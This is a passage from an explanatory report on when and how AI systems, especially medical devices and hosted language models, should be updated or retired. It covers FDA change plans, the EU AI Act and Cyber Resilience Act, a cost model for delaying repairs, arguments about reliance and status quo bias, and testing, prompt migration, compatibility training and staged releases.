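If the retrained model passes every test, the company records the results and releases it without a new submission. It also updates the device's labelling so that users know what has changed. If the model fails a test, the company can't release it under the plan.

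| Change to the X-ray software | New submission? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new hospitals' scans, with every planned test passed | No |
| The same retraining, but with a planned test skipped or failed | Very likely |
| Detecting pneumonia as well as collapsed lungs | Yes, because the intended use changes |
| Lowering a pass mark in the plan | Generally yes |
| Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen | No, with or without a plan |

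A device that departs from its plan would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

A plan helps least with unexpected problems. If the X-ray company discovers that its model makes mistakes on X-rays that show pacemakers, and the plan doesn't cover the kind of change needed to fix this, the company must again decide whether the fix is worth an ordinary review. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) similarly object that manufacturers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate the changes they will need, and that a plan is only as flexible as the regulator allows.

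### How one device changed under its plan

Fibresolve is software that reads chest CT scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from more than 200 other lung diseases. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written partly by the manufacturer, describes an update under that plan.

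Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the software falls back on version 1 when any of these is missing. The plan required version 2 to meet the same minimum standards as the original, which were to detect more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of those without it. The company also had to show that version 2 did not fall 10 or more percentage points below version 1 on either measure.

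The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients, so they disagreed on ten. Since version 2 got six more patients right overall, it must have corrected eight readings and made two new errors, which are negative flips. The overall gain is small enough to be due to chance, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge, but the company only had to show that the update did no serious harm.

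They argue that such improvements could have taken years to reach patients under the older rules. That is plausible, but they don't measure how much time the plan saved.

### Can a plan be too loose?

Regulators review changes because some changes have killed people. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Its maker had replaced the hardware safety locks of an earlier model with software. The earlier model had some of the same software faults, but its locks had kept them from hurting anyone. A reviewer who asked what would happen without the locks might have prevented the deaths.

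With a change plan, the FDA has to ask such questions before the new version exists. It doesn't intend to re-examine later whether changes made under the plan were adequate. The tests it accepts at the start therefore matter a lot, and Fibresolve's have some weaknesses.

One is the 10-point margin, which amounts to about eight of the 83 patients with the disease. The minimum standards limit how far performance can fall, but a new version could still have passed after missing a few more patients than the old one. A margin like this is more dangerous if a company compares each version only with the one before, because several small declines can add up to a large one. Fibresolve's makers avoided this problem by comparing version 2 with the version that the FDA originally authorised.

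The FDA applies a similar safeguard when a company seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed before those changes.

Another weakness is that Fibresolve's makers had already used the same 300 patients to validate version 1, a reuse they list as a limitation. A company that tried 20 versions on the same patients and kept the best might choose one that happened to suit those patients. The scans also came from collections made between 2005 and 2018, so they provide little evidence of how either version performs on newer scanners. A plan for a device that will stay in use for years should require some new test cases for each update.

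These are stronger reasons for writing stricter plans than for preferring a full review of every update, because a reviewer who saw only the same 300 patients would miss the same problems.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or performs a safety function in certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the existing customer will keep using the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*.

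Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. But most medical AI devices on the market don't learn by themselves; their makers retrain them and release a new version. The exemption doesn't mention such devices, but the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes, so a planned retraining is probably exempt too.

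*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider has to describe planned changes. A statement like "we will retrain the model every year on recent data" might be enough, or the provider might have to name the data sources and pass marks, as the FDA recommends. The Commission has to issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*.

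The question also matters to companies that build products on somebody else's model. Suppose a firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants using a snapshot from OpenAI. When OpenAI retires the snapshot, the firm must move to another model and decide whether the switch is a substantial modification. The firm could reduce the uncertainty by describing in its first assessment how it would choose and test a replacement.

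Nobody can yet observe how the rule affects updates, because the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

- to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring;
- to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices.

The technical standards were late, which was one reason for the delay. Only one had come out by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

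### A reward for leaving old systems alone

The postponed rules also exempt high-risk systems that go on sale before the relevant date, unless the provider makes a significant change to the design. The provider may even keep selling new copies, as long as the design stays the same.

Suppose two companies sell similar hiring tools, one from November 2027 and the other from January 2028. The newer tool has to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The older one doesn't, and its maker could still be selling it to private employers in 2031 without meeting them. If the maker then found that the tool underrated older applicants, it would have to consider whether retraining was a significant design change. If it was, the company would have to meet all these requirements to fix one fault.

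Lawmakers included this exemption because a company can't easily redesign a finished product to meet standards that didn't exist when it was built. But the exemption also rewards companies for leaving their products unchanged, which discourages updates more than the cost of a single review would. The EU requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them. A similar deadline for systems intended for private customers would have weakened the incentive while still giving companies time to prepare.

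Medical devices sold in the EU must also meet separate device rules, which may require another assessment for an update. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change plans to those rules. Lawmakers were still debating the proposal in August 2026, according to Freyer and colleagues.

### When the law requires updates

By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to fix vulnerabilities without delay, and normally to supply free security updates throughout a support period. That period must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. As adopted, the Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

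Approval rules create legal work for a manufacturer that changes its product, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act makes it illegal for a manufacturer to leave a known vulnerability without a remedy. That duty would have helped some of the plant operators whose suppliers had stopped issuing patches, although the operators would still have had to find a safe time to install the patches.

The duty covers only security flaws, so a company wouldn't have to retrain a model merely because it reads images from new scanners badly. It ends with the support period. It also excludes medical devices that fall under the EU's device regulations, so it doesn't balance the X-ray company's incentives.

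The Act also requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, so that customers can accept a repair without accepting other changes. This is fairly easy when the repair is a new filter in front of a model, but much harder when it requires retraining, which may also change the model's ordinary answers.

Some AI systems will fall under both the EU's AI Act and its Cyber Resilience Act. The 2026 regulation partly coordinates the two, because a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's. But a provider could still be required to repair a flaw quickly and then find that the repair was a substantial modification. Providers should therefore plan for security repairs in their original assessment, including who will test them in an emergency.

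### Do companies hold back updates?

None of the available evidence measures whether companies withhold updates because of safety rules. Freyer and colleagues write that the cost and paperwork of reassessment "often" lead manufacturers to sell AI devices whose models don't change. They give no figures, and one of them works for Philips, which makes medical devices. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that without good change plans, reviews could delay improvements, but this is a prediction.

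In the best count, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a change plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). They call the low number a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers to using these plans remain unidentified.

The count doesn't measure how many repairs companies held back. The FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so companies applied for many of these devices before they knew what a plan should contain. Some may not have intended to retrain their models, and others may prefer to update their devices through an ordinary submission when they need to. Companies that do have a plan may never use it.

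The same study gives some support to the worry that plans are too loose. Only 72% of the plans had public documents that covered all four elements: the list of changes, the testing protocol, the impact assessment and the method of notifying users. The FDA may have seen the missing details, but doctors and patients could not check them. Of the plans that said how users would learn of a change, 70% relied on labelling or instructions, and only 30% promised to write to users directly. A radiologist who has learned to compensate for a model's tendencies could easily overlook a revised instruction leaflet.

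Researchers could test the claim about withheld updates by measuring how long manufacturers took to release a repair after discovering a fault. They would need confidential company records, which the FDA could obtain more easily. Simply comparing devices with and without plans could mislead, because the companies that write plans may be the ones most willing to update anyway. Researchers would learn more by following the same manufacturers before and after they adopted a plan, and by counting both the repairs that arrived sooner and the updates that harmed patients.

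## When does a reliability argument justify delay, and when does it become a veto?

A device maker that postpones an update because a review would be too expensive has at least compared two costs. People who oppose a change because they depend on a system often mention only the disruption. Their argument usually goes like this:

1. People rely on the system.
2. A change would disrupt them.
3. Therefore nobody should change it.

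The statements about reliance and disruption are often true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Anyone who accepts it is probably also assuming some things that people seldom say aloud:

- The disruption would cost more than the fault will.
- Preparation can't reduce the disruption enough to matter.
- The people who pay for the delay count for less than the people whom the change would disrupt.

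These assumptions are sometimes reasonable. A spelling mistake on a screen does almost no harm, so even a small disruption from fixing it may do more. Users can repair a prompt if they have time to prepare, but preparation can't do much for someone who wants the company of GPT-4o and no other model. Customers who were promised six months' notice may also have a special claim on the provider, but that promise doesn't oblige other people to put up with harm in the meantime.

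Delaying a change to a faulty AI system is much easier to defend than refusing it permanently. A customer who asks for a delay only has to show that using the time to prepare will prevent enough disruption to outweigh the harm the fault does in the meantime.

### A simple model of delay

The following model is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Suppose a provider can repair a fault today or wait *t* days while its customers prepare.

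- *B* is the cost of the disruption if the provider makes the change today, here $100,000.
- *k* is the speed at which preparation reduces that cost. At 0.05, preparation removes about 5% of the remaining disruption each day and halves it in two weeks.
- *h* is the harm that the fault does each day, here $1,000.

After *t* days, the change would cause disruption of *B*·e^(−*kt*), and the fault would already have cost *h*·*t*. The total is therefore:

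Total cost = *B*·e^(−*kt*) + *h*·*t*

Another day's wait is worthwhile as long as preparation removes more disruption that day than the fault does harm. Preparation removes disruption at a rate of *kB*·e^(−*kt*) a day, which shrinks over time because customers have less left to do. The best moment to make the change is when this rate has fallen to *h*, which gives:

*t* = (1/*k*) · ln(*kB*/*h*)

With the figures above, the best delay is 20 × ln 5, or about 32 days. By then the cost of disruption has fallen to $20,000 and the fault has cost about $32,000, for a total of about $52,000, roughly half the cost of making the change at once. A provider that waits about 99 days loses the whole benefit, because the total is back to $100,000.

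| Harm from the fault each day | Best delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 170 days | $190 |
| $100 | 78 days | $9,800 |
| $1,000 | 32 days | $52,000 |
| $2,500 | 14 days | $85,000 |
| $5,000 | None | $100,000 |

If the fault causes at least $5,000 of harm a day, it does at least as much harm on the first day as preparation could prevent, so the provider should make the change at once.

The formula gives an unlimited delay only when *h* is zero, meaning the fault costs nobody anything. If the fault costs even $1 a day, the formula justifies less than six months of preparation.

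Someone who opposes the change might reply that preparation can't remove every loss. If $60,000 of the $100,000 is unavoidable, preparation can reduce only the other $40,000, and the best delay falls from 32 days to 14. The total cost is then about $94,000, so the change is worth making if people will keep using the system for more than about 94 days. An unavoidable loss is therefore a reason to ask whether the change is worthwhile, especially if the system will soon close anyway, but not a reason to wait longer.

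A customer can also object that the new version is worse than the old one, even counting the old one's fault. If so, the provider shouldn't release it. But this objection is about the replacement's quality, and it would be just as strong if nobody depended on the old version.

Nobody knows these figures exactly, and faults rarely do the same harm every day. A fault may do nothing for months and then cause a serious accident. A 1% chance each day of a $500,000 accident is an expected loss of $5,000 a day, so the provider should act at once even though nothing will happen on most days. The harm can also rise during the delay, for example when attackers learn of a security flaw that plant operators have not yet patched.

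The model adds everyone's costs together, but a firm might count only its own. Suppose the meter-reading firm would bear the disruption, while wrong bills cost households $900 of the $1,000 a day. If the firm counts only its own $100 a day, it will want to wait 78 days. That delay would cost the firm and the households about $80,000 in total, compared with $52,000 for a 32-day delay.

### Waiting while dependence grows

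Delay reduces disruption in this model only because customers use the time to prepare. Suppose they do nothing and more people start using the system, so the cost of changing it grows by 10% every 30 days. After 180 days, the change would cause $177,000 of disruption, and the fault would have cost another $180,000. The total is almost seven times the cost of a 32-day delay that customers use to prepare.

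Dependence grows partly because people rely on things the provider never promised. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the contract promises. For example, a provider may guarantee nothing about speed, but customers still write software that fails if answers arrive later than usual. The meter-reading firm's instruction to round up depended on a bug. Engineers sometimes have to reproduce old bugs deliberately in a new version, which is called bug-for-bug compatibility.

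Hyrum's law means that almost any change to a popular system will disrupt somebody, even if the change repairs a dangerous fault. A provider therefore can't decide which changes to avoid just by asking whether somebody will be disrupted. Customers who oppose a change have a much better case if they can say what would break, how badly, and how long they need to fix it.

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a related problem in 1980. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, engineers in 1908 could easily have altered the car's design, but nobody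 could have predicted its effects on air pollution. People now know the effects, but the car is hard to change because other technologies have grown up around it and many of them would have to change too, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment.

Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners expect demand to grow and build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, so the forecast appears to have been right. A provider can get into a similar circle with an old model. It keeps the model because many customers depend on it, new customers choose the model because it is still available, and the provider then has more evidence that it can't be withdrawn. Closing the old model to new customers during a delay would break the circle without taking anything from existing customers.

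Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. If mistakes are rare or trivial, the money may be wasted. When a need is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be better. Croy adds that nobody can make this choice sensibly without some ability to predict what will go wrong. Collingridge denied that people have this ability with a new technology.

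Croy's objection is a good argument against making every product as easy to correct as possible. It is weaker against a provider whose AI model is already in service, because that provider can make a rough estimate from its records of past faults. In the cost model above, suppose that better test cases and clearer instructions would let customers prepare twice as fast. The best delay would fall from 32 days to 23, and the total cost from $52,000 to $33,000. These improvements would therefore be worth up to about $19,000, even if the provider made only one such repair.

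### Is the present version best, or only familiar?

People tend to prefer whatever they already have, and this can affect their judgement of reliability. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service at a higher price.

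Both groups can't have been so well matched to their service by luck. Bostrom and Ord call an unjustified preference for the existing state of affairs "status quo bias", and they propose a test for it. Under their test, someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce a quantity should explain why the present amount is best. Without a good explanation, there is reason to suspect bias.

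Users who oppose an update that would make a chatbot less flattering could ask themselves whether they would like it to be more flattering. If they wouldn't, they need a reason to think its maker happened to find the right amount of flattery. This test works less well for retirement, because a company either keeps a model available or doesn't, so there is no opposite change to consider.

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often pass the test. One good answer is that the cost of the change would exceed its benefits. For example, making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit but would require new clothes, buildings and vehicles. Another good answer is that the possible losses are larger than the possible gains. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, since an uncertain change may also turn out better than expected.

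The meter-reading firm could pass the test too. It has adjusted its prompt to the bug, so its bills would get worse if the model read the last digit either higher or lower. But the present version is best for the firm because of a prompt that the firm wrote and can rewrite. Its answer therefore justifies a delay of about as long as the rewrite takes.

Some philosophers think that Bostrom and Ord are too suspicious of people who prefer things as they are. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that this preference is sometimes fully rational. Nebel draws on G. A. Cohen, who held that people have a reason to preserve an existing valuable thing even if they could replace it with something equally good or better. In the Bible, for example, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Job still has reason to regret losing his first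 children, because the new ones don't replace them.

Nebel's argument fits some of the #keep4o protesters, who said that their companion would not be the same on another model. It doesn't fit the meter-reading firm, which values its model only for the numbers it produces. Nebel also says that the reason to preserve something can be outweighed, so it isn't a veto. Cohen's principle is mainly about destruction, so it gives less support to users who have lost access to a model whose weights are still stored.

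One of Nebel's examples helps to separate attachment from the difficulty of changing. A genie offers to move Britain's traffic to the right-hand side of the road overnight, with new signs and with drivers who vividly remember driving on the right. Many people would see no remaining reason to prefer the left. An AI provider could similarly ask its customers whether they would still object to a change if somebody rewrote and tested all their prompts tonight, at no cost to them. Customers who would no longer object need time and help, but more preparation time won't settle the objections of the rest, who either value the old model for its own sake or think the new one is worse.

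Other critics defend caution more generally. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they overlooked a way to justify preferring the status quo. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that the feelings behind status quo bias probably still have some adaptive value. The Claude Code complaints showed that such unease can be justified, so a provider should investigate it even without a complete explanation. But if a thorough investigation finds nothing, unease alone is a weak reason to leave a known fault in place.

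### How American law treats reliance

American law offers an example of how to take reliance seriously without letting it prevent a change. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) was about DACA, a programme for some immigrants who had come to the country as children without authorisation. It let them stay and apply for work permits for two years at a time. About 700,000 people had used it when the department decided in 2017 to end it.

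Everyone in the case agreed that the department had the power to end DACA. The Court ruled, by five votes to four, that it had done so improperly, partly because it had not considered how people relied on the programme. Their lawyers said these people had started degrees and careers, bought homes and had children on the assumption that the programme would continue.

The government replied that nobody could claim to rely on a programme that conferred no legal rights and lasted only two years at a time. The Court accepted that these limits might weaken claims of reliance, but said the department itself had to determine whether people relied on the programme, judge how serious their reliance was, and weigh it against other concerns. It could, for example, have considered later end dates for people finishing a course of study or medical treatment. The Court did not require the department to grant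 any such extension, and said it might reasonably conclude that other interests mattered more.

This law governs federal agencies, so it doesn't bind OpenAI or Anthropic when they retire a model. But a company could follow the same steps by finding out who uses the model and for what, considering more time for a researcher halfway through an experiment, and then retiring the model anyway. A retirement date published at launch would weaken customers' later objections, much as DACA's two-year terms might have done, but the company would still have to consider those objections.

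The department's legal objection was to the benefits that came with DACA, such as work permits. The Court faulted it for not considering whether to end only those benefits and keep the protection from deportation. Similarly, a provider that finds a fault in one part of a system should consider whether it can repair or remove that part alone. The Court also refused to consider new reasons that the department offered nine months later. A company that explains a retirement only after people protest gives them little chance to answer its real reasons beforehand.

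Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented on this point, thought an unlawful programme should end at once, whatever people had built on it. A provider may likewise have to withdraw a model immediately if it is helping someone plan an attack, even if other people rely on it. But not every serious fault is an emergency. The department had let some people renew for another two years to make the closure easier to administer, so it could at least have considered doing more for people who needed time.

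### Four questions to ask

People can use these questions to judge a request to leave a system alone:

- **What change would be acceptable?** A customer who can describe an acceptable new version, or name a date, is asking for a delay. One who would reject every version and every date is asking for a veto.
- **Is the standard correct service or familiarity?** A provider can test for correct service, but a version that has to behave exactly like the old one will fail whenever it corrects a mistake.
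- **Who bears the cost of the delay?** A delay is harder to justify when other people pay for it, especially if they don't know about it.
- **Is anyone using the time to prepare?** Test results and a rewritten prompt are good evidence of preparation. A second request for more time, with nothing done since the first, is evidence against it.

In the first of two invented cases, a hospital uses an AI model to pick out the laboratory results a doctor should see first. The provider wants to replace it with a new version, mainly because the old one writes some dates in the wrong order. Staff spend an hour a day checking the dates by hand. The hospital asks for six weeks before the switch.

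In the other case, a city benefits office uses a chatbot that wrongly tells some disabled people they don't qualify for help with rent. The provider has fixed this in a new version, and its tests have found no new errors about eligibility. The office wants to keep the old version because staff know its answers and have written their training guides around them.

| | Hospital | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
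| What change would be acceptable? | A version that finds at least as many urgent results | Only one that matches the existing guides |
| Correct service or familiarity? | Correct service, measured on 2,000 past results | Familiarity, since some answers in the guides are wrong |
| Who bears the cost of delay? | Staff, who check the dates | Applicants, who lose money for rent |
| Is anyone using the time? | Yes, staff are comparing the two versions | No, the office had three months and left the guides as they were |

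The hospital should get its six weeks. The delay requires about 42 hours of checking, while a new version that missed urgent results could lead to a patient's death. The benefits office should switch now. Outdated guides will inconvenience its staff for a while, but some applicants could lose their homes if they believe the chatbot. If the provider had not yet tested its correction, the office would have a reason to wait for those tests, but it should send questions about disability to its staff in the meantime so that people don't keep getting wrong answers.

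The hospital's case for delay could also weaken. If a doctor mistook an old result for a new one because of a wrong date, the delay would be hurting patients as well as staff, and the hospital should bring the switch forward or tighten its checks. If the comparison was still unfinished after six weeks, the provider would have good reason to refuse another six unless the hospital could explain what had gone wrong and when it would finish.

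## How can a system be updated without becoming less dependable?

When customers get extra time before a change, their software teams can test the new version, adapt the prompts, release the new version gradually and keep the option of returning to the old one, roughly in that order. The company that trains the model can also make the new version more compatible with the old one. Each method misses some faults, so most teams need several.

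### Preparing a test

A team should first pin a snapshot, so it has a fixed version to compare with the new one. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which is about industrial equipment, also recommends logging the model's name with every decision. If someone finds a bad answer, the team can tell which version produced it.

Pinning a model version only postpones the move to a new one, and many teams then move too late. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied changes to open-source software on GitHub and estimated that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Not all of these programs were in active use, and Kim's coders classed only 40% of the late moves as repairs to a live product. Few developers seem to have tested the replacement, since only 4.5% of their messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression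 suite (tests that check whether something that used to work has broken).

A good test suite comes from real use. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact set of test cases that covers the most important tasks and past failures. The team reruns these tests whenever the model, the prompt or the documents the system draws on for answers change, checking for new factual errors or weaker refusals and ignoring harmless differences in wording.

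Grouping similar cases, as *CASPER* (2026) proposes, also helps. Suppose the meter-reading firm has 500 test photographs, 100 of them taken through dirty glass. If accuracy on those 100 falls from 95% to 80%, the overall score drops by only 3 points, and the firm could easily overlook the problem.

The team should run each test case several times. Suppose a model's success rate on a case falls from 95% to 70%. A single run has only a 30% chance of failing. If the team runs the case ten times and flags it after three or more failures, it has a 62% chance of catching the decline and only about a 1% chance of flagging a case that is still at 95%. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that a silent change in the provider's infrastructure may be the cause, but with so few runs,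 the difference could be due to chance.

Repeated runs produce more answers than people can grade, so teams often have another model grade them, and that model also makes mistakes. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-support service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. On the company's own questions, the team's best automatic grader accepted about 90% of the answers that people judged correct, but also 38% of those that people judged wrong. With those error rates, a true difference of 10 points between two models shows up as only about 5. The team graded 146 answers by hand and used the results to correct the automatic scores and calculate their margins of error.

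They then ruled out models that broke the required output format, answered too slowly or were not clearly better than the old one. Their main choice, Qwen3-32B, answered about 10 percentage points more of the company's questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku, with a 90% interval of 4 to 16 points. But they compared average scores, which can hide negative flips, where the new model gets a question wrong that the old one got right.

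### Predicting what will break

Testing would take less work if a team could predict which answers an update will break. In August 2026 Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign in six updates to open models, using six benchmarks. One candidate was the new model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Other candidates measured how far the update had shifted the probabilities behind an answer.

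Low confidence was the best warning on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while comparisons between the two versions helped more often with code and harder mathematics. Confidence worked much less well under realistic conditions, where a company usually doesn't know which of the old model's answers were right. On one multiple-choice benchmark, Sheng and Lu found that confidence ranked a broken answer as riskier than an unbroken one 82% to 85% of the time among questions the old model had got right, but only 59% to 63% of the time across all questions. Guessing would give 50%.

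Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of three trials produced a clear gain, of 1.8 points, because going back also undid positive flips, where the new model had corrected the old one's mistakes. Most of these signals require access to the model's internal values, so customers of closed commercial models can't use them and have to run the tests instead.

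### Rewriting the prompts that fail

Tursio, a company whose software turns ordinary questions into database searches, built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. It had to move to GPT-4.5-preview and then to GPT-4.1 as OpenAI withdrew the earlier models. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's old prompts passed all its tests with the original model, 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview and 98% with GPT-4.1. Among other errors, the newer models sometimes invented column names. GPT-4.1 also followed instructions more literally, so the prompts had to spell out things that the original model had inferred.

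Tursio now uses a five-step procedure:

1. Run 110 questions, drawn from customers' real use, on the new model and note which fail.
2. Rewrite the prompts behind the failures.
3. Use the provider's prompting guide for the new model as a reference.
4. Rerun the questions, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until all of them pass.
5. Run the product's ordinary regression tests. If any fail, add more questions to the set and start again.

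With new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues say the procedure reduces this to a couple of weeks, though some of the saving may be due to practice. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers rewrote the prompts until they passed those tests. A team can guard against this by setting aside some real cases that nobody looks at until the prompts are finished.

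Rewriting a prompt doesn't always improve it. Casey and colleagues tried adapting theirs by hand, with an Amazon tool and with a program that searches for better prompts. None of the new versions was clearly better than the original on both of their test sets. One raised correctness on the company's questions by about 8 points, but it also increased "I don't know" answers from 2.1% to 7.5%. Tursio therefore seems wise to change only the prompts that fail.

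### Training a model to keep its old successes

Customers can only adapt to a new model, but the provider can change how it trains one. Ordinary training rewards correct answers, whether or not the old model also got them right. Compatibility training adds a penalty for moving away from the old model. Yan and colleagues calculate theirs for each training image as follows:

Penalty = (*α* + *β*·*c*) · *D*

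*D* is the distance between the two models' scores for the image, and *c* is 1 if the old model labelled it correctly and 0 if not. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, the penalty for a given distance is six times as large when the old model was right as when it was wrong. The weights have to be chosen carefully, because when Yan and colleagues raised *β* to 20, the model made more new errors than it did with no penalty.

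Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, adapted the idea to language models. They train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the new model, and calculate a penalty for each token of the training text:

Penalty = *m*·KL(old, adapted) + (1 − *m*)·KL(new, adapted)

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. When the adapted model predicts the wrong token, *m* is 1 and training pulls it towards the old model; otherwise, *m* is 0 and training pulls it towards the new model.

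Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, deal with image models that have to learn new categories, which often makes them worse at the old ones. Their main formula is:

Loss = −log( e^(*z*(*y*) + Δ(*y*)) / Σ e^(*z*(*i*) + Δ(*i*)) )

Here *z*(*i*) is the model's score for category *i*, *y* is the correct category, and the sum covers all categories. Δ is 0 for old categories and a positive number, *k*, for new ones, which gives new categories a head start only during training. Suppose "cat" is an old category, "dog" is a new one, and a picture of a cat scores equally for both. Ordinary training would treat the model as 50% sure of "cat". With *k* = 1.5, training treats it as only 18% sure, and so pushes it to recognise cats more clearly. Ricci and colleagues combine this with Yan and colleagues' penalty, applied to both the old model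 and an ordinary new one, which requires training an extra model.

The table gives one result for each method, with negative flips as a share of all cases.

| Method | Update | Negative flips, ordinary → compatible | Error rate, ordinary → compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Same image model, trained again | 6.44% → 2.35% | 30.3% → 30.5% |
| Echterhoff and colleagues | Llama 1 to Llama 2, choosing how a passage continues | 10.27% → 6.10% | 27.1% → 20.5% |
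| Ricci and colleagues | Image model with twice as many categories | 9.15% → 6.09% | 32.9% → 32.8% |

All three methods left some negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues' adapter works best when the two versions are about equally accurate. When Microsoft's small model Phi 1.5 replaced the much weaker Phi 1, the adapter hardly reduced negative flips in mathematics, and accuracy fell from 30% to 27%.

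Compatibility training can also preserve the old model's faults. Yan and colleagues got their best results when the new model copied some of the old one's wrong answers too, and much worse results when it ignored those answers entirely. Echterhoff and colleagues see an advantage in repeating a mistake that the new model can't correct, because users may have learned to cope with it. The meter-reading firm, for example, uses a prompt that allows for a digit that always comes out low. But some consistent errors are harmful, such as always underrating older job applicants. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method could pass on such biases, and they did not test for this.

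A provider should therefore drop the penalty for examples that involve a known fault, and check separately that the fault has gone.

### Releasing the new version in stages

Even a good test set leaves out some of what users will send. In shadow running, the new model answers real requests but users see only the old model's answers. A canary release then gives the new model to a small share of users. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment with AI agents that control robots, in which shadow running exposed 25 problems per trial that isolated tests had missed.

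Shadow running costs extra because two models answer every request, and unlike a canary release, it can't show how people react to the new answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests a canary release that tests a new prompt on 5% to 10% of requests for 24 to 48 hours. That would be long enough to catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, but rarer faults take longer to appear. If a service handles 10,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, a fault that affects one request in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing on the first day.

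The team should decide beforehand which result will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends. If engineers change the new version during the trial, they should normally treat it as a new candidate and test it again. The paper also distinguishes between kinds of tool. A canary release may be enough for a tool that only writes summaries, but one that can change records may need a person to approve each action.

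Rolling back an update can take more than restoring the old model, because a prompt written for the new model may not suit the old one. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore advises teams to restore the whole configuration together, including any data the model depends on.

There is also little research on staged release when users' requests are changing, according to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026). If accuracy drops the week a new model is released, the model may be worse or the requests may be harder. A team can usually tell which by running the old and new models on similar requests in the same week.

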